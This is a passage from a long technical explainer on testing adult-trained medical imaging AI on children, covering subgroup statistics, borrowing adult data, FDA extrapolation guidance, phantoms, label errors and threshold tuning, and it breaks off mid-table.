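If there are no real differences, twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. An evaluation that splits results by age, sex, hospital and machine, with several measures for each, soon reaches twenty tests.

The Holm-Bonferroni correction deals with this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant. If the testers planned two tests, one for sensitivity and one for specificity, the p-value of 0.017 for the children's lower sensitivity becomes 0.033, which is still significant. If they had also compared the sexes and the two kinds of X-ray machine on both measures, there would be six tests, and the corrected p-value would be 0.10, which is not significant. Comparisons added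 out of curiosity can therefore make the most important result non-significant, which is a reason to name the main comparison in advance.

Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme the results for a group of a given size must be to classify it as disadvantaged. The invented test set has two sick infants. If the model missed both, the p-value for the comparison with adults would be 0.011. Correcting for six tests would raise it to 0.067, so even the worst possible result would not be significant. It therefore makes little sense to test infants separately, though their results should still be in the table.

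A correction for multiple comparisons can't fix the problem of choosing a group because its results looked bad. Someone who looks through the errors, notices that most are in girls under five with portable radiographs, and then tests that group has in effect made hundreds of comparisons and reported one. Sutariya and Petersen call this HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Only new cases can confirm the finding, as with an age limit moved after seeing the results. With thousands of patients, testers can search one half of the data and confirm the finding in the other half, but ten sick children are too few to split.

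### The analysis step by step with meval

The toolbox meval, by Sutariya and Petersen, automates most of this. A tester would use it roughly as follows.

1. Prepare a table with one row per image, giving the model's score, the reference diagnosis and the patient's age band, sex, hospital and machine. The toolbox doesn't need the model itself. Their chest X-ray example keeps one image per patient, which removes the problem of repeated images beforehand.
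2. Choose measures that can be compared between groups. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are suitable. The F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve change with prevalence. The expected calibration error changes with sample size, so it would differ between 40 children and 960 adults even if the model were equally well calibrated in both.
3. Set the smallest group to analyze and the number of characteristics to combine, such as age with sex.
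4. Calculate the intervals. The toolbox uses Wilson for sensitivity and specificity. For AUROC it uses DeLong's method in larger groups and Newcombe's in groups of up to 50 or when the model separates sick from healthy perfectly, because DeLong's intervals are unreliable there.
5. Compare each group with its complement rather than with every other group, which keeps the number of tests down. For girls under two, the complement is males aged two or over, since both characteristics have to differ.
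6. Obtain p-values by shuffling the group labels many times and seeing how often a difference as large as the real one turns up. The toolbox divides each difference by its standard error first, so that the test works for groups of unequal size.
7. Apply the Holm-Bonferroni correction.

In the toolbox's skin cancer example, accuracy differed significantly between several groups, mostly because the share of malignant lesions differed. No difference in AUROC was significant. Accuracy is also a poor choice for comparing children with adults, because the share of patients with the disease can differ between them.

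### Searching for groups nobody defined

The search for hidden groups mentioned earlier, in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used an algorithm to sort chest radiographs into 15 groups by the tested model's scores and by image features from a second, general model. Sensitivity for an enlarged heart ranged from 10% to 98% across these groups, compared with 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded data.

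Part of that spread comes from how the algorithm formed the groups. It used the model's own scores, so it put images with high scores into one group, where sensitivity was bound to be high (98%) and specificity low (2%). Only that group's AUROC differed significantly from the rest. Other groups are more useful. Some consisted largely of side views or of patients with support devices such as tubes, which a tester could check directly, though several had no explanation in the recorded data.

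The method needs many images. Its smallest group had 223 images, so it could hardly pick out eight infants among 1,000 radiographs. In a large paediatric test set, it might help to find children for whom age alone doesn't explain the errors.

### Why the overall AUROC is not an average

Overall sensitivity, being a weighted average, always lies between the groups' lowest and highest. Overall AUROC has no such limits, because it also compares patients from different groups. Let $P_i$ be the number of cases with the finding in group $i$ and $N_j$ the number without it in group $j$, with $P$ and $N$ the totals. Then

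$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_i \sum_j \frac{P_i}{P} \cdot \frac{N_j}{N} \cdot \text{AUROC}_{ij}$$

where $\text{AUROC}_{ij}$ is the chance that a random sick patient from group $i$ scores higher than a random healthy patient from group $j$. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, set out this breakdown, and Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, derive it by sorting all the pairs of sick and healthy cases according to their groups.

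Another invented test set has 160 sick and 200 healthy adults, and 40 sick and 300 healthy children. The model has an AUROC of 0.80 in each group but generally gives adults higher scores than children.

| Sick patient | Healthy patient | Pairs | Share of pairs | AUROC for these pairs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Adult | 32,000 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.256 |
| Child | Child | 12,000 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.096 |
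| Adult | Child | 48,000 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.456 |
| Child | Adult | 8,000 | 0.08 | 0.525 | 0.042 |
| All | All | 100,000 | 1.00 | | 0.85 |

The overall AUROC is 0.85, which is higher than in either group. Nearly half of the pairs compare a sick adult with a healthy child, and the model gets these right partly by giving adults higher scores. If most of the sick patients were children instead, with 40 sick and 300 healthy adults and 160 sick and 200 healthy children, the overall AUROC would be 0.68, even though the model's performance within each group would be the same.

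Overall AUROC can be much higher than the AUROC within each group. In a mapping example from *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025), the AUROC is 0.73 for a whole region but 0.47 and 0.50 for its two halves, which is about chance level. Overall AUROC can also be lower than the AUROC within each group. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs a score that is perfect within every group but ranks all patients in one group above all patients in the next. With two groups of equal size, each half sick, its overall AUROC is only 0.75. A hospital comparing products by overall AUROC would reject it in favor of one that scores 0.80 both overall and within each group.

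This can affect real comparisons too. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 ways of predicting a language model's errors on four tasks. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method did better on every task but worse overall for some mix of the tasks.

Whether pairs of one child and one adult matter depends on how the hospital uses the score. If radiologists work through a single queue sorted by score, a sick child ranked below healthy adults waits longer, and the hospital should report all four AUROCs. Kallus and Zhou found a similar ranking problem in a score predicting who would reoffend. Its AUROC was slightly higher among Black defendants than white ones (0.74 and 0.70). But when a Black defendant who didn't reoffend was compared with a white defendant who did, the score rated the Black defendant as safer only 60% of the time. With the races reversed, it rated the defendant who didn't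 reoffend as safer 81% of the time. If the model only flags images above a threshold, or children have their own queue, the AUROC within each age group is the relevant one.

### A results table

A results table should give the number of patients with and without the condition in each group, because the total alone can mislead. In the hidden-subgroup study, sensitivity for an enlarged heart among 1,696 radiographs with a pneumothorax was 39%, plus or minus 25 percentage points. The margin was wide despite the size of the group, evidently because few of its patients had an enlarged heart.

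The table below shows results for the original 1,000 radiographs. The figures for each hospital and age band are invented, but they add up to the earlier totals. The table gives counts before percentages, lists the hospitals separately and includes the smallest groups. Any patients without a recorded age would have their own row. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. The p-values are for the two comparisons planned in advance, after the Holm-Bonferroni correction.

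| Group | Patients | Sick cases detected | Sensitivity | Healthy cases left unflagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, hospital A | 540 | 146 of 160 | 91% (86 to 95) | 392 of 440 | 89% (86 to 92) |
| Adults, hospital B | 330 | 70 of 80 | 88% (78 to 93) | 256 of 280 | 91% (88 to 94) |
| All adults | 870 | 216 of 240 | 90% (86 to 93) | 648 of 720 | 90% (88 to 92) |
| Under 2, hospital C | 8 | 1 of 2 | Too few (9 to 91) | 4 of 6 | Too few (30 to 90) |
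| 2 to 11, hospital C | 19 | 3 of 5 | Too few (23 to 88) | 11 of 14 | 79% (52 to 92) |
| 12 to 17, hospital C | 13 | 2 of 3 | Too few (21 to 94) | 9 of 10 | 90% (60 to 98) |
| All children | 40 | 6 of 10 | 60% (31 to 83) | 24 of 30 | 80% (63 to 90) |
| Adults minus children | | | 30 points (6 to 59), p = 0.033 | | 10 points (−1 to 27), p = 0.12 |

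## What can be learned from very few children or none

Sometimes testers can't find more than ten sick children, because the disease is rare or a decision can't wait. They can supplement a result like 6 out of 10 with other information, such as adult results, results from related patient groups or simulated scans. Using any of these means assuming that it reflects how the AI would perform on the missing children, and with so few children tested, the conclusion can depend on that assumption.

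### Adding adult results at a reduced weight

The simplest method counts each adult as a fraction of a child. The FDA's *Leveraging Existing Clinical Data for Extrapolation to Pediatric Uses of Medical Devices* (2016), a guidance document for manufacturers, describes it under the name "power prior". The tester picks a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for the adults, and the estimated sensitivity in children is

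$$\frac{1 + x_c + w\,x_a}{2 + n_c + w\,n_a}$$

where the model detected $x_c$ of $n_c$ sick children and $x_a$ of $n_a$ sick adults. The added 1 and 2 come from a uniform prior, the starting assumption that every sensitivity from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The method assumes that sensitivity is the same in both groups, and the weight expresses how far the tester trusts that.

The results below are for the invented test set (6 of 10 children, 216 of 240 adults). If the assumptions hold, a 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

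| Weight on adults | Adults count as | Estimated sensitivity in children | 95% credible interval | Chance that it exceeds 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 patients | 58% | 31 to 83% | 5% |
| A tenth | 24 patients | 79% | 65 to 91% | About 50% |
| Half | 120 patients | 87% | 81 to 92% | 99% |
| Full | 240 patients | 88% | 84 to 92% | Over 99.9% |

If a hospital requires a sensitivity above 80%, the model can fail or easily pass on the same ten children, depending on the weight given to the adult data. Even a weight of a tenth, which sounds cautious, adds the equivalent of 24 adults to the ten children. If the model had missed all ten sick children, its estimated sensitivity would still be 63% at that weight and 86% at full weight.

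Borrowing from the adult data helps if children resemble adults. Suppose the true sensitivity is 90% in both groups and the model detects nine of the ten children. The estimate for children is 83% without the adult data and 88% when the adult data are given a tenth of their full weight, which is closer to the true value. But if the true sensitivity in children is 60%, a typical result is six out of ten, and the interval with the adult data at a tenth of their weight (65 to 91%) excludes the true value. In the invented test, the children's result conflicts with the adults' (p = 0.017 before correction), which is a good reason not to combine them.

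Testers who borrow adult data anyway should set its weight before seeing the results and also report the estimate without borrowing. They can also report the weight at which the conclusion changes, so that readers can judge whether that much borrowing is reasonable. Here the estimate passes 80% once the adults are weighted at about 11%, equivalent to 26 patients.

### Letting the data choose the weight

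A fixed weight can't respond if the children turn out to differ from the adults. The FDA also describes hierarchical models, which borrow more when the groups' results are similar and less when they differ. Empirical Bayes shrinkage is a simple version. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, write the estimate for one group as

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + A}\, f + \frac{A}{\sigma^2 + A}\, Z$$

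$Z$ is the group's own result, $f$ is a prediction from the other groups, $\sigma^2$ is the sampling variance of $Z$, and $A$ measures how far groups' true performance tends to lie from the predictions. The tester calculates each group's result and its variance, fits a regression to predict the results, estimates $A$ from the prediction errors that sampling can't explain, and combines $Z$ and $f$. A small group has a large $\sigma^2$, so its estimate moves most of the way to the prediction.

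For the ten sick children, $\sigma^2$ is 0.6 × 0.4 / 10, or 0.024. Suppose the prediction is the adults' sensitivity, 90%. If true sensitivities typically differ from predictions by 5 percentage points, $A$ is 0.0025, the children's own result gets 9% of the weight, and the estimate is 87%. If they typically differ by 15 points, the estimate is about 75%.

So the answer depends on $A$, which can't be estimated reliably from one group of adults and one of children. The FDA warns of the same problem when there is only one adult study to borrow from. Fogliato and colleagues had from 40 to more than 200 groups in each dataset.

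They tested the method mainly on language models answering questions, with groups defined by topic. They repeatedly drew small samples from large question sets and compared the estimates with the results on the full sets. On average, shrinkage had about 30% less squared error than each group's own result, and its intervals were about 20% narrower. With exactly ten questions per group, the typical reduction in squared error was 19%. This is about the same reduction as adding two more questions per group, since the squared error of a group's own result is inversely proportional to the group's size.

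The narrower intervals also have a weaker guarantee. Fogliato and colleagues point out that the 95% coverage holds on average across all groups, not for each one. The intervals could be right for almost every group of adults and usually wrong for infants, and the average coverage could still be 95%. They advise anyone who cares about only some of the groups against the method's usual goal of minimizing average error.

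### Predicting a group's result from its features

Structured regression borrows from groups that share some feature with the small one, such as the same hospital or sex. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, start with each group's own result $Z_a$. They describe every group by a list of features $\phi^a$, which includes its age band, sex and race, averages such as the number of previous hospital visits, and a marker unique to that group. They then choose the coefficients $\theta$ that minimize

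$$\sum_a \frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\left(\theta_0 + \theta \cdot \phi^a - Z_a\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

The first part rewards fitting the groups' results, with less weight on the noisier ones. The second part penalizes large coefficients. With no penalty, the method returns each group's own result, and with a very large penalty, it returns the same value for every group. Herlihy and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and checking the predictions on the rest.

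Their main test used records of adult diabetes patients and a model that predicted readmission to hospital. They treated the results on 73,988 admissions as the truth, drew samples of 5,000, and divided each sample into 32 groups by race, age and sex. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients. The regression was much more accurate than the groups' own results, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two simpler shrinkage methods, including empirical Bayes, did about as well.

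The method assumes that shared features explain most of the differences between groups, an assumption that fits infants poorly. If a chest X-ray model fails on infants because it mistakes the thymus for disease, adults at the same hospital provide no information about that error. Only the infants' age marker or their unique marker can represent it, and the penalty pulls both towards zero unless the data are strong, which they are not with only two sick infants.

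Model-based metrics use the model's scores instead of its right and wrong answers. Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, proceed in five steps:

1. Choose a formula for how scores are distributed, for example a bell curve whose center depends on the diagnosis, age, sex and other features.
2. Fit it to all patients at once, so that similar groups inform each other.
3. Check on held-out patients whether it describes each group's scores at least as well as a simple curve drawn from that group alone. If it doesn't, revise the formula or go back to the group's own result.
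4. Simulate many scores for each group and calculate the false positive rate, AUROC or another measure from them.
5. Repeat with resampled patients to get confidence intervals.

Scores are more informative than yes-or-no results because they show by how much the model missed a child. If sick children's scores follow a bell curve and the sensitivity is near 60%, estimating it from ten scores gives a standard error about a fifth smaller than estimating it from ten yes-or-no results, even without using data from adults.

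Miller and colleagues tested the method on simulated heart-risk predictions and on the same diabetes records. The estimates were generally more accurate than the groups' own results, with the largest gains in the smallest groups. However, a formula that was too simple could give much less accurate estimates than no borrowing, even in some of the larger groups. The check in step 3 detected this problem, but ten sick children provide little data for that check. Miller and colleagues describe their intervals as slightly overconfident. In the tests by Herlihy and colleagues, the intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have, and the estimates were less accurate than those from structured regression.

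None of these tests used medical images or children. They give good reason to think that borrowing reduces the average error across many adult groups, but they don't show that it gives a more accurate estimate for infants.

### When borrowing hides the gap

All of these methods pull unusual results towards the average, but a test on children is usually meant to show whether their result is unusual. Herlihy and colleagues also applied structured regression to five commercial speech recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers. The error rate was highest for Black men and lowest for white women, and the regression moved both rates towards the average. It moved them further when the analysis counted speakers instead of recordings, because the groups were then smaller. The methods therefore shrink real gaps most for the groups with the least data.

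Sharing data between groups also makes their estimates correlated, which Miller and colleagues note complicates measuring the difference between them. A tester should look for a gap using each group's own cases, as in the results table, and treat a borrowed estimate as a supplement.

A large conflict between the groups is a reason to stop borrowing, but finding no conflict is only weak support for borrowing. In the diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues could not detect any variation between groups in the share of positive cases missed. They concluded that the groups were too small to show whether performance differed, not that it was equal.

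Results from other children are usually better to borrow than results from adults. If another hospital has tested the same product on children of the same ages, its results could be added at a reduced weight. But even these results may match on one measure and differ on another. The South Korean and German chest X-ray tests found similar sensitivity but different rates of false alarms, so borrowing between those hospitals would have worked for sensitivity but given both misleading estimates of false alarms.

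### The FDA's questions about similarity

The FDA guidance provides questions for deciding whether borrowing is reasonable before looking at any statistics. Manufacturers answer them separately for effectiveness and safety. The guidance covers patients under 22, a higher limit than in most imaging studies. The right-hand column applies the questions to an adult chest X-ray tool that a hospital wants to use in infants.

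| Question, in shortened form | Chest X-ray tool in infants |
|---|---|
| Does the disease occur in children? | Yes, for example pneumonia |
| Do the adult data include a relevant measure? | Yes, sensitivity and specificity |
| Is the device in contact with the body, in a way that differs in children? | No, it is software |
| Do device characteristics differ, including normal values? | Yes, the normal limit for heart size is higher |
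| Do children have unique characteristics that matter? | Yes, a large thymus |
| Does the disease differ? | Yes, in prevalence and often in appearance |
| Are there other important differences? | Possibly, such as portable machines and movement |

If the answer to either of the first two questions is "no", adult data cannot be borrowed. If the answers to the other five are all "no" and the adult data are of high quality, the FDA may accept full extrapolation, in which adult data completely replace children's data. The FDA expects full extrapolation to be rare for safety. A "yes" to any of the last five questions generally allows partial extrapolation at most, in which a statistical model combines adult data with data from children. Three of those answers are clearly "yes" for the X-ray tool, so adult results alone would not be enough.

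Partial extrapolation needs a measured feature that explains the difference between adults and children and whose values overlap between the two groups. The guidance gives the real example of replacement heart valves. Children need smaller valves and outgrow them, but the differences in effectiveness depended on valve size rather than age, and extensive adult data existed for the relevant sizes. The FDA agreed that 15 children for each valve size and position, combined with the adult data, could be enough to show effectiveness. It also recommended a study after approval to follow long-term results.

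It's hard to find a feature like valve size for a chest X-ray tool. Body size might support borrowing adult data for a fifteen-year-old, since teenagers and adults overlap in size, but not for a six-month-old, whose chest is unlike any adult's. The FDA likewise considers it more reasonable to extend data from young adults to adolescents than to newborns. It adds that if the children's results differ too much from the adults', the children's data must be sufficient on their own, so a plan that relies on borrowing can still end with too few children.

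The guidance doesn't apply to devices that go through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *FDA Clears AI-Powered CT Triage Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Hall, 2025) reports such a clearance for a tool that flags bleeding in the skull. Developers of similar tools can still use the questions as a checklist.

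### Child-sized phantoms and simulated patients

A phantom is an object of known composition that stands in for a patient in a scanner. Physical phantoms come in several sizes. *Low-dose lung CT*, for example, describes scanning phantoms of an adult, a five-year-old and a newborn at 13 dose levels and reconstructing the images with deep learning. Digital phantoms exist only in software, so a tester can create any size without exposing a child to radiation.

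In *Pediatric evaluations for deep learning CT denoising* (2024), Nelson, Kc and colleagues at the FDA tested denoising, in which a neural network removes the graininess from low-dose CT images. They used digital phantoms, which are simulated versions of standard test objects, with diameters matching patients from newborns to 18-year-olds. They simulated CT scans with adult settings for the adult size and children's settings for the smaller ones, ran the images through a network trained on adults, and measured noise, sharpness and the visibility of faint objects.

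The network reduced noise by 60% in adult-sized phantoms and by less in smaller ones. An earlier summary, *Pediatric-Specific Evaluations for Deep Learning CT Image Reconstruction and Denoising Techniques* (Nelson, Kc and colleagues, 2023), reports no change in image quality for the younger and smaller sizes. One cause was that staff use a narrower field of view (the width of the area the image covers) for children. This changes the texture of the noise, and the network had learned the adult texture.

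Unlike most comparisons of children with adults, this one varied only size and scan settings, so it could identify a specific cause that developers can correct in training.

Testing with phantoms relies on the assumption that they reproduce the properties that matter. As a check, Nelson and colleagues repeated the noise measurements on digital phantoms with realistic children's anatomy and found the same trend. The FDA's *Pediatric IQ Phantoms*, the public version of the tool, is meant to reveal differences in performance between patient sizes, not to estimate performance in real children. Its documentation notes that children differ from adults in more than size and that the simulated scanner is idealized, omitting scattered X-rays, for example. It recommends confirming the results with physical phantoms.

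A plain cylindrical phantom can also give misleading results for software trained on patient scans. Im, Halliburton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Patient-derived PixelPrint phantoms for evaluating clinical imaging performance* that the sharpness and noise of images produced by deep learning depend on the object scanned, so simple geometric phantoms can't fully show how the software performs on patients. They instead 3D-printed a lung phantom from a patient's CT scan and put it inside rings of two sizes to imitate a small and a medium-sized patient.

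Phantoms are more useful for testing tools that process images than for testing tools that find disease. Scans of water cylinders can show that a denoiser fails at small sizes, but they can't measure how often a model misses pneumonia in toddlers.

### Synthetic images

Another option is to generate artificial images of children with a second AI model, but these images are limited by that model's training data. If it was trained on images of ten sick children, it produces variations on those ten. If it was trained mostly on adults, its images may look like scaled-down adults. In either case, the tested model might do well because the artificial images lack the features that make real images of children difficult.

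Adding synthetic images doesn't make up for having few real children in the test set. A sensitivity measured on 10,000 synthetic images would have a confidence interval less than two percentage points wide, but the interval would describe the generator's output. The sample size to report would still be the number of real children, which is ten.

Altering real images is more useful for finding weaknesses. Testers could shrink adult scans, add noise or insert a small artificial nodule, then see how the model's output changes. A model that no longer detects many of the findings once a scan is shrunk will probably have trouble with children, but still detecting them all is only one of several necessary checks.

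### Testing the nearest age group

A test set with no infants may still include older children. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) cites a test of an adult-trained tool for bleeding in the skull on children aged 6 to 17. Results from that age range are reasonable evidence for a similar ten-year-old, weaker evidence for a four-year-old, and almost none for a newborn.

Performance doesn't always decline steadily as patients get younger. In the lung-outlining study described earlier, extending the trend from the two older age groups would have given a predicted Dice score of about 0.72 for children under 2, but the actual score was 0.37. A poor result in the nearest age group is therefore better evidence that a model will do poorly in younger children than a good result is that it will do well. Even a poor result can mislead, since one brain-outlining model did better at ages 2 to 4 than in adults.

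Healthy children may also be easier to find than sick ones. The FDA's catalog of testing tools includes *A Normative Dataset of Healthy Pediatric Cranial Computed Tomography (CT) Images* (FDA, 2026). Scans of healthy children can help measure how often a head CT tool raises false alarms, but not how many bleeds it misses.

### When there are no children at all

Reweighting can't help when a group is absent from the test set. If children make up 25% of the target population and none of the test set, the weight for children would be 0.25 divided by zero.

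Statisticians call the missing requirement positivity. Robertson, Steingrimsson and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating subgroup effects in generalizability and transportability analyses*, state it for clinical trials, where researchers want to apply a treatment's measured effect to a wider population:

$$\Pr(\text{in the study} \mid X = x) > 0$$

Every kind of patient in the target population must have some chance of being included in the test set. If infants had no chance, the test data are equally compatible with a sensitivity of 0% and of 100% in infants.

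Even when the test set includes no children, the results in adults limit what the overall sensitivity can be. Suppose a quarter of a hospital's patients with the disease are children, and the sensitivity in adults is 90%. Overall sensitivity is then 0.75 × 90% plus 0.25 times the unknown sensitivity in children, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The overall figure therefore lies between 67.5% and 92.5%, before allowing for chance variation in the adult results. Narrowing this range without testing children requires an assumption about the sensitivity in children.

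Software may give an estimate for children without warning that the data don't support it. If the only patients under 18 in the test set are 16 or 17, a program that weights by "under 18" will count each of these teenagers many times and report the result as if it applied to all children. A regression of sensitivity on age, fitted to people aged 20 to 80, can also give a value for a two-year-old, but only by assuming that the same trend continues below age 20.

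Combinations of features can be missing too. The invented test set has infants, but none whose X-ray came from a fixed machine, and it has no children from hospitals A or B. Robertson and colleagues point out that positivity is hard to check when there are many features, and that for a single subgroup it only has to hold within that subgroup. A claim about children aged 12 to 17 therefore doesn't need infants in the test set, but it does need children of that age from the kinds of hospitals the claim covers.

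If the test set includes no children, a tester can report that performance in children is unknown and give specific reasons to expect trouble, such as a failure on small phantoms or poor results from similar tools.

Results from only a few children can be strong evidence that a tool works differently in them than in adults. Suppose a tool has a false alarm rate of 10% in adults and flags three of the first five healthy toddlers tested. If the adult rate applied to toddlers, the chance of at least three false alarms would be less than 1%. Finding no false alarms in five toddlers would be much less informative, because that would happen 17% of the time even if the true rate were 30%.

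## Finding out why results differ between children and adults

Once testers have ruled out chance as the cause of a gap in results between children and adults, they need to find the actual cause, because the fix depends on it. Changing the threshold takes little work, while retraining takes many more images of children, and neither helps if the reference labels are wrong. A gap can also have several causes. The table lists the usual ones, roughly in the order it makes sense to check them.

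| Possible cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer reference labels | Experts reread a random sample from each age group | Relabel and recalculate |
| Badly placed threshold | Compare AUROC within each group, then try other thresholds | Set a separate threshold for children |
| Harder cases | Compare children with adults whose cases are equally hard | Train on more hard cases, and state what the model misses |
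| Different machines or settings | Compare patients imaged in the same way | Change the imaging settings, or train on such images |
| Unfamiliar anatomy | See where the false alarms fall, then retrain with children's images | Keep the retrained model, or exclude the affected ages or findings |

The first check is of the labels, because wrong labels distort every other check. The second is of the threshold, because testers already have the scores they need for it.

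### Poorer reference labels

Suppose a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% at every age. Of 1,000 children, 100 have pneumonia, but the radiologist who labels the images also records pneumonia in 5% of the healthy children, so 145 are labeled as having it. The model flags 90 of the 100 children with pneumonia and four or five of the 45 mislabeled children, so its measured sensitivity is 65%. If pneumonia is equally common in adults but the radiologist mislabels only 1% of the healthy ones, measured sensitivity in adults is 83%. The 18-point gap comes entirely from label errors. Measured specificity is still 90% in both groups, so a large gap in sensitivity with hardly any gap in specificity is one reason to suspect the labels.

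The example assumes that the model and the radiologist make unrelated errors. A radiologist who sees the model's output first may repeat some of its errors, which makes the model look better than it is.

In *Investigating label bias and representational sources of age-related disparities in medical segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) measured how much labels can distort the gap in a model's accuracy between age groups. They used breast MRI scans of 1,506 women, each with two outlines of the tumor, one from expert radiologists and one from software. They trained a model on equal numbers of women from three age groups and scored it against both sets of outlines. Against the experts' outlines, the mean Dice score was 0.73 in women up to 40 and 0.77 in those over 55, a gap of 0.040. Against the software's outlines, the gap was 0.056, 40% larger. When they trained the model on the software's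 outlines instead, the gap measured against the experts' outlines grew to 0.066.

Better labels reduced the gap but did not remove it. Parikh and colleagues then gave each age group the same number of easy and hard training cases, and the gap hardly changed (0.036). They conclude that younger women's tumors are intrinsically harder to learn. This is plausible, but they defined a hard case partly by how badly the software had outlined it, which may not capture what makes a case hard. All the patients were adults, so the study shows that label quality can vary with age but doesn't show how much it varies in children.

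Labels in the studies of children may also be unreliable. According to the details Laborie and colleagues list for their 20 studies, a single radiologist supplied the reference answers in three, and at least three others don't specify who labeled the children's images. In two more, experts corrected outlines drawn by software and may have left some of its errors in place.

To check the labels, two experts can reread a random sample of images from each age group without seeing the model's output. Testers then compare how often the original label was wrong in children and in adults. Rereading only the images on which the model and the label disagree would be quicker, but it corrects only labels that count against the model, so the model's score can only rise. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem in Freiburg because they settled disagreements between two human readings of the same radiograph.

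### A threshold in the wrong place

A model can rank children's images well and still miss many sick children if children's scores are lower overall than adults'. Shin, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points*, looked for this problem in Lunit INSIGHT, the chest X-ray software tested earlier in South Korea and Freiburg. They used 7,357 radiographs of patients under 19 from the same South Korean hospital. For each finding and age group, they chose the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on radiographs from the first six months, then tested it on radiographs from the next three months.

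The results for pneumothorax in children aged 2 or under show both the promise and the limits of this approach:

| Period | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 15% (adult) | 50% | 99.8% | 0.978 |
| First six months | 3% (new) | 100% | 94.3% | 0.978 |
| Next three months | 15% (adult) | 40% | 99.7% | 0.959 |
| Next three months | 3% (new) | 60% | 96.9% | 0.959 |

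At the adult threshold, the software missed half of the cases in the first period despite an AUROC of 0.978. The missed children had scores below 15%, but those scores were still higher than most healthy children's. (The review by Laborie and colleagues gives the improvement as 50% to 60%, which combines the starting figure from one period with the final figure from the other.)

The perfect sensitivity in the first period means little, because the researchers chose the threshold on those same radiographs. The published rates imply that only about eight radiographs in the first period and five in the second showed a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), so the new threshold found three cases instead of two in the second period. False alarms rose from 3 to 31 per 1,000 radiographs without a pneumothorax. If the group includes everyone under 3, that is nearly 40 more false alarms for one additional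 pneumothorax detected.

A new threshold can also make results worse. For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, the best threshold for the youngest children in the first period was 8%. Using it in the second period raised the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 3.8% without detecting any more cases.

The method used by Shin and colleagues gives a point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity, even when healthy children far outnumber sick ones. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* describes a way to account for false alarms more directly. The researchers measured sensitivity on 563 radiographs with many abnormal cases and the alert rate on 15,786 routine ones. They lowered the threshold until gaining another 1% in sensitivity would have raised the alert rate by more than 1%. For pleural effusion in outpatients, sensitivity rose from 46.8% to 87.2%.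 They set separate thresholds for inpatients and outpatients, and a hospital could do the same by age if the vendor lets it change them.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so a poorly set threshold produces a recognizable pattern. If the threshold is too high for children, there are more missed cases and fewer false alarms than in adults. In the invented test of 1,000 radiographs, both sensitivity and specificity were lower in children, so changing the threshold alone could not raise both to the adult level.

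Lotfinia and colleagues found this trade-off between racial groups at the hospital whose results appeared earlier. Among patients under 40, their chest radiograph models raised false alarms in a median of 13 of 100 radiographs of Hispanic patients and 28 of 100 radiographs of White patients. But the models also detected fewer of the Hispanic patients' findings (50 of 100, compared with 70 of 100 for White patients). Retraining did not help, as the typical gap in false alarms between racial groups was about the same for models built on race-balanced data as for models built on a network with random, untrained settings.

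Unlike the racial gaps, many of the age gaps within hospitals also appeared in AUROC. This is indirect evidence that a new threshold may not close a gap in children.

### The dispute over missed diagnoses

Before these results, researchers had already argued over thresholds and labels, but about race and sex rather than children. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in 2021 that chest X-ray models were more likely to classify sick patients as healthy if the patients were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US program for people on low incomes. They called this underdiagnosis.

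Bernhardt and colleagues replied that the groups also differed in disease prevalence and label accuracy, which made the finding hard to interpret. Glocker and colleagues tested a model on two large collections and found that racial groups had similar ROC curves but different error rates at the shared threshold. When they resampled the test sets to balance race, age and prevalence, some differences shrank. Lotter later reduced an underdiagnosis gap by choosing separate thresholds for different X-ray views, without retraining the model.

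Later work partly supports both sides. Lotfinia and colleagues compared racial groups within the same hospital, X-ray view and age band. The gap in false alarms was still significant in 88 of 117 models, so differences in those three factors don't fully explain it. No gap in AUROC was significant, which agrees with Glocker's finding. But these narrower groups were so small that an AUROC gap had to be about 0.14 to be significant, so a moderate gap could have gone undetected.

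The dispute also showed that a model can miss more sick patients in one group without being worse at reading that group's images. A patient sent home with a missed diagnosis is harmed either way, but a new threshold might have prevented the miss.

### Harder cases

Children's cases can be harder for any reader, and lung nodules are the clearest example. These are small round spots on a chest CT, and in a child with cancer some of them may be metastases. Hardie and colleagues (2023) tested two detection systems trained on adults on scans from 59 children aged 4 to 17 with known or suspected cancer. They counted the 288 nodules that measured 3 to 30 mm. Laborie and colleagues give these sensitivities:

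| System | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
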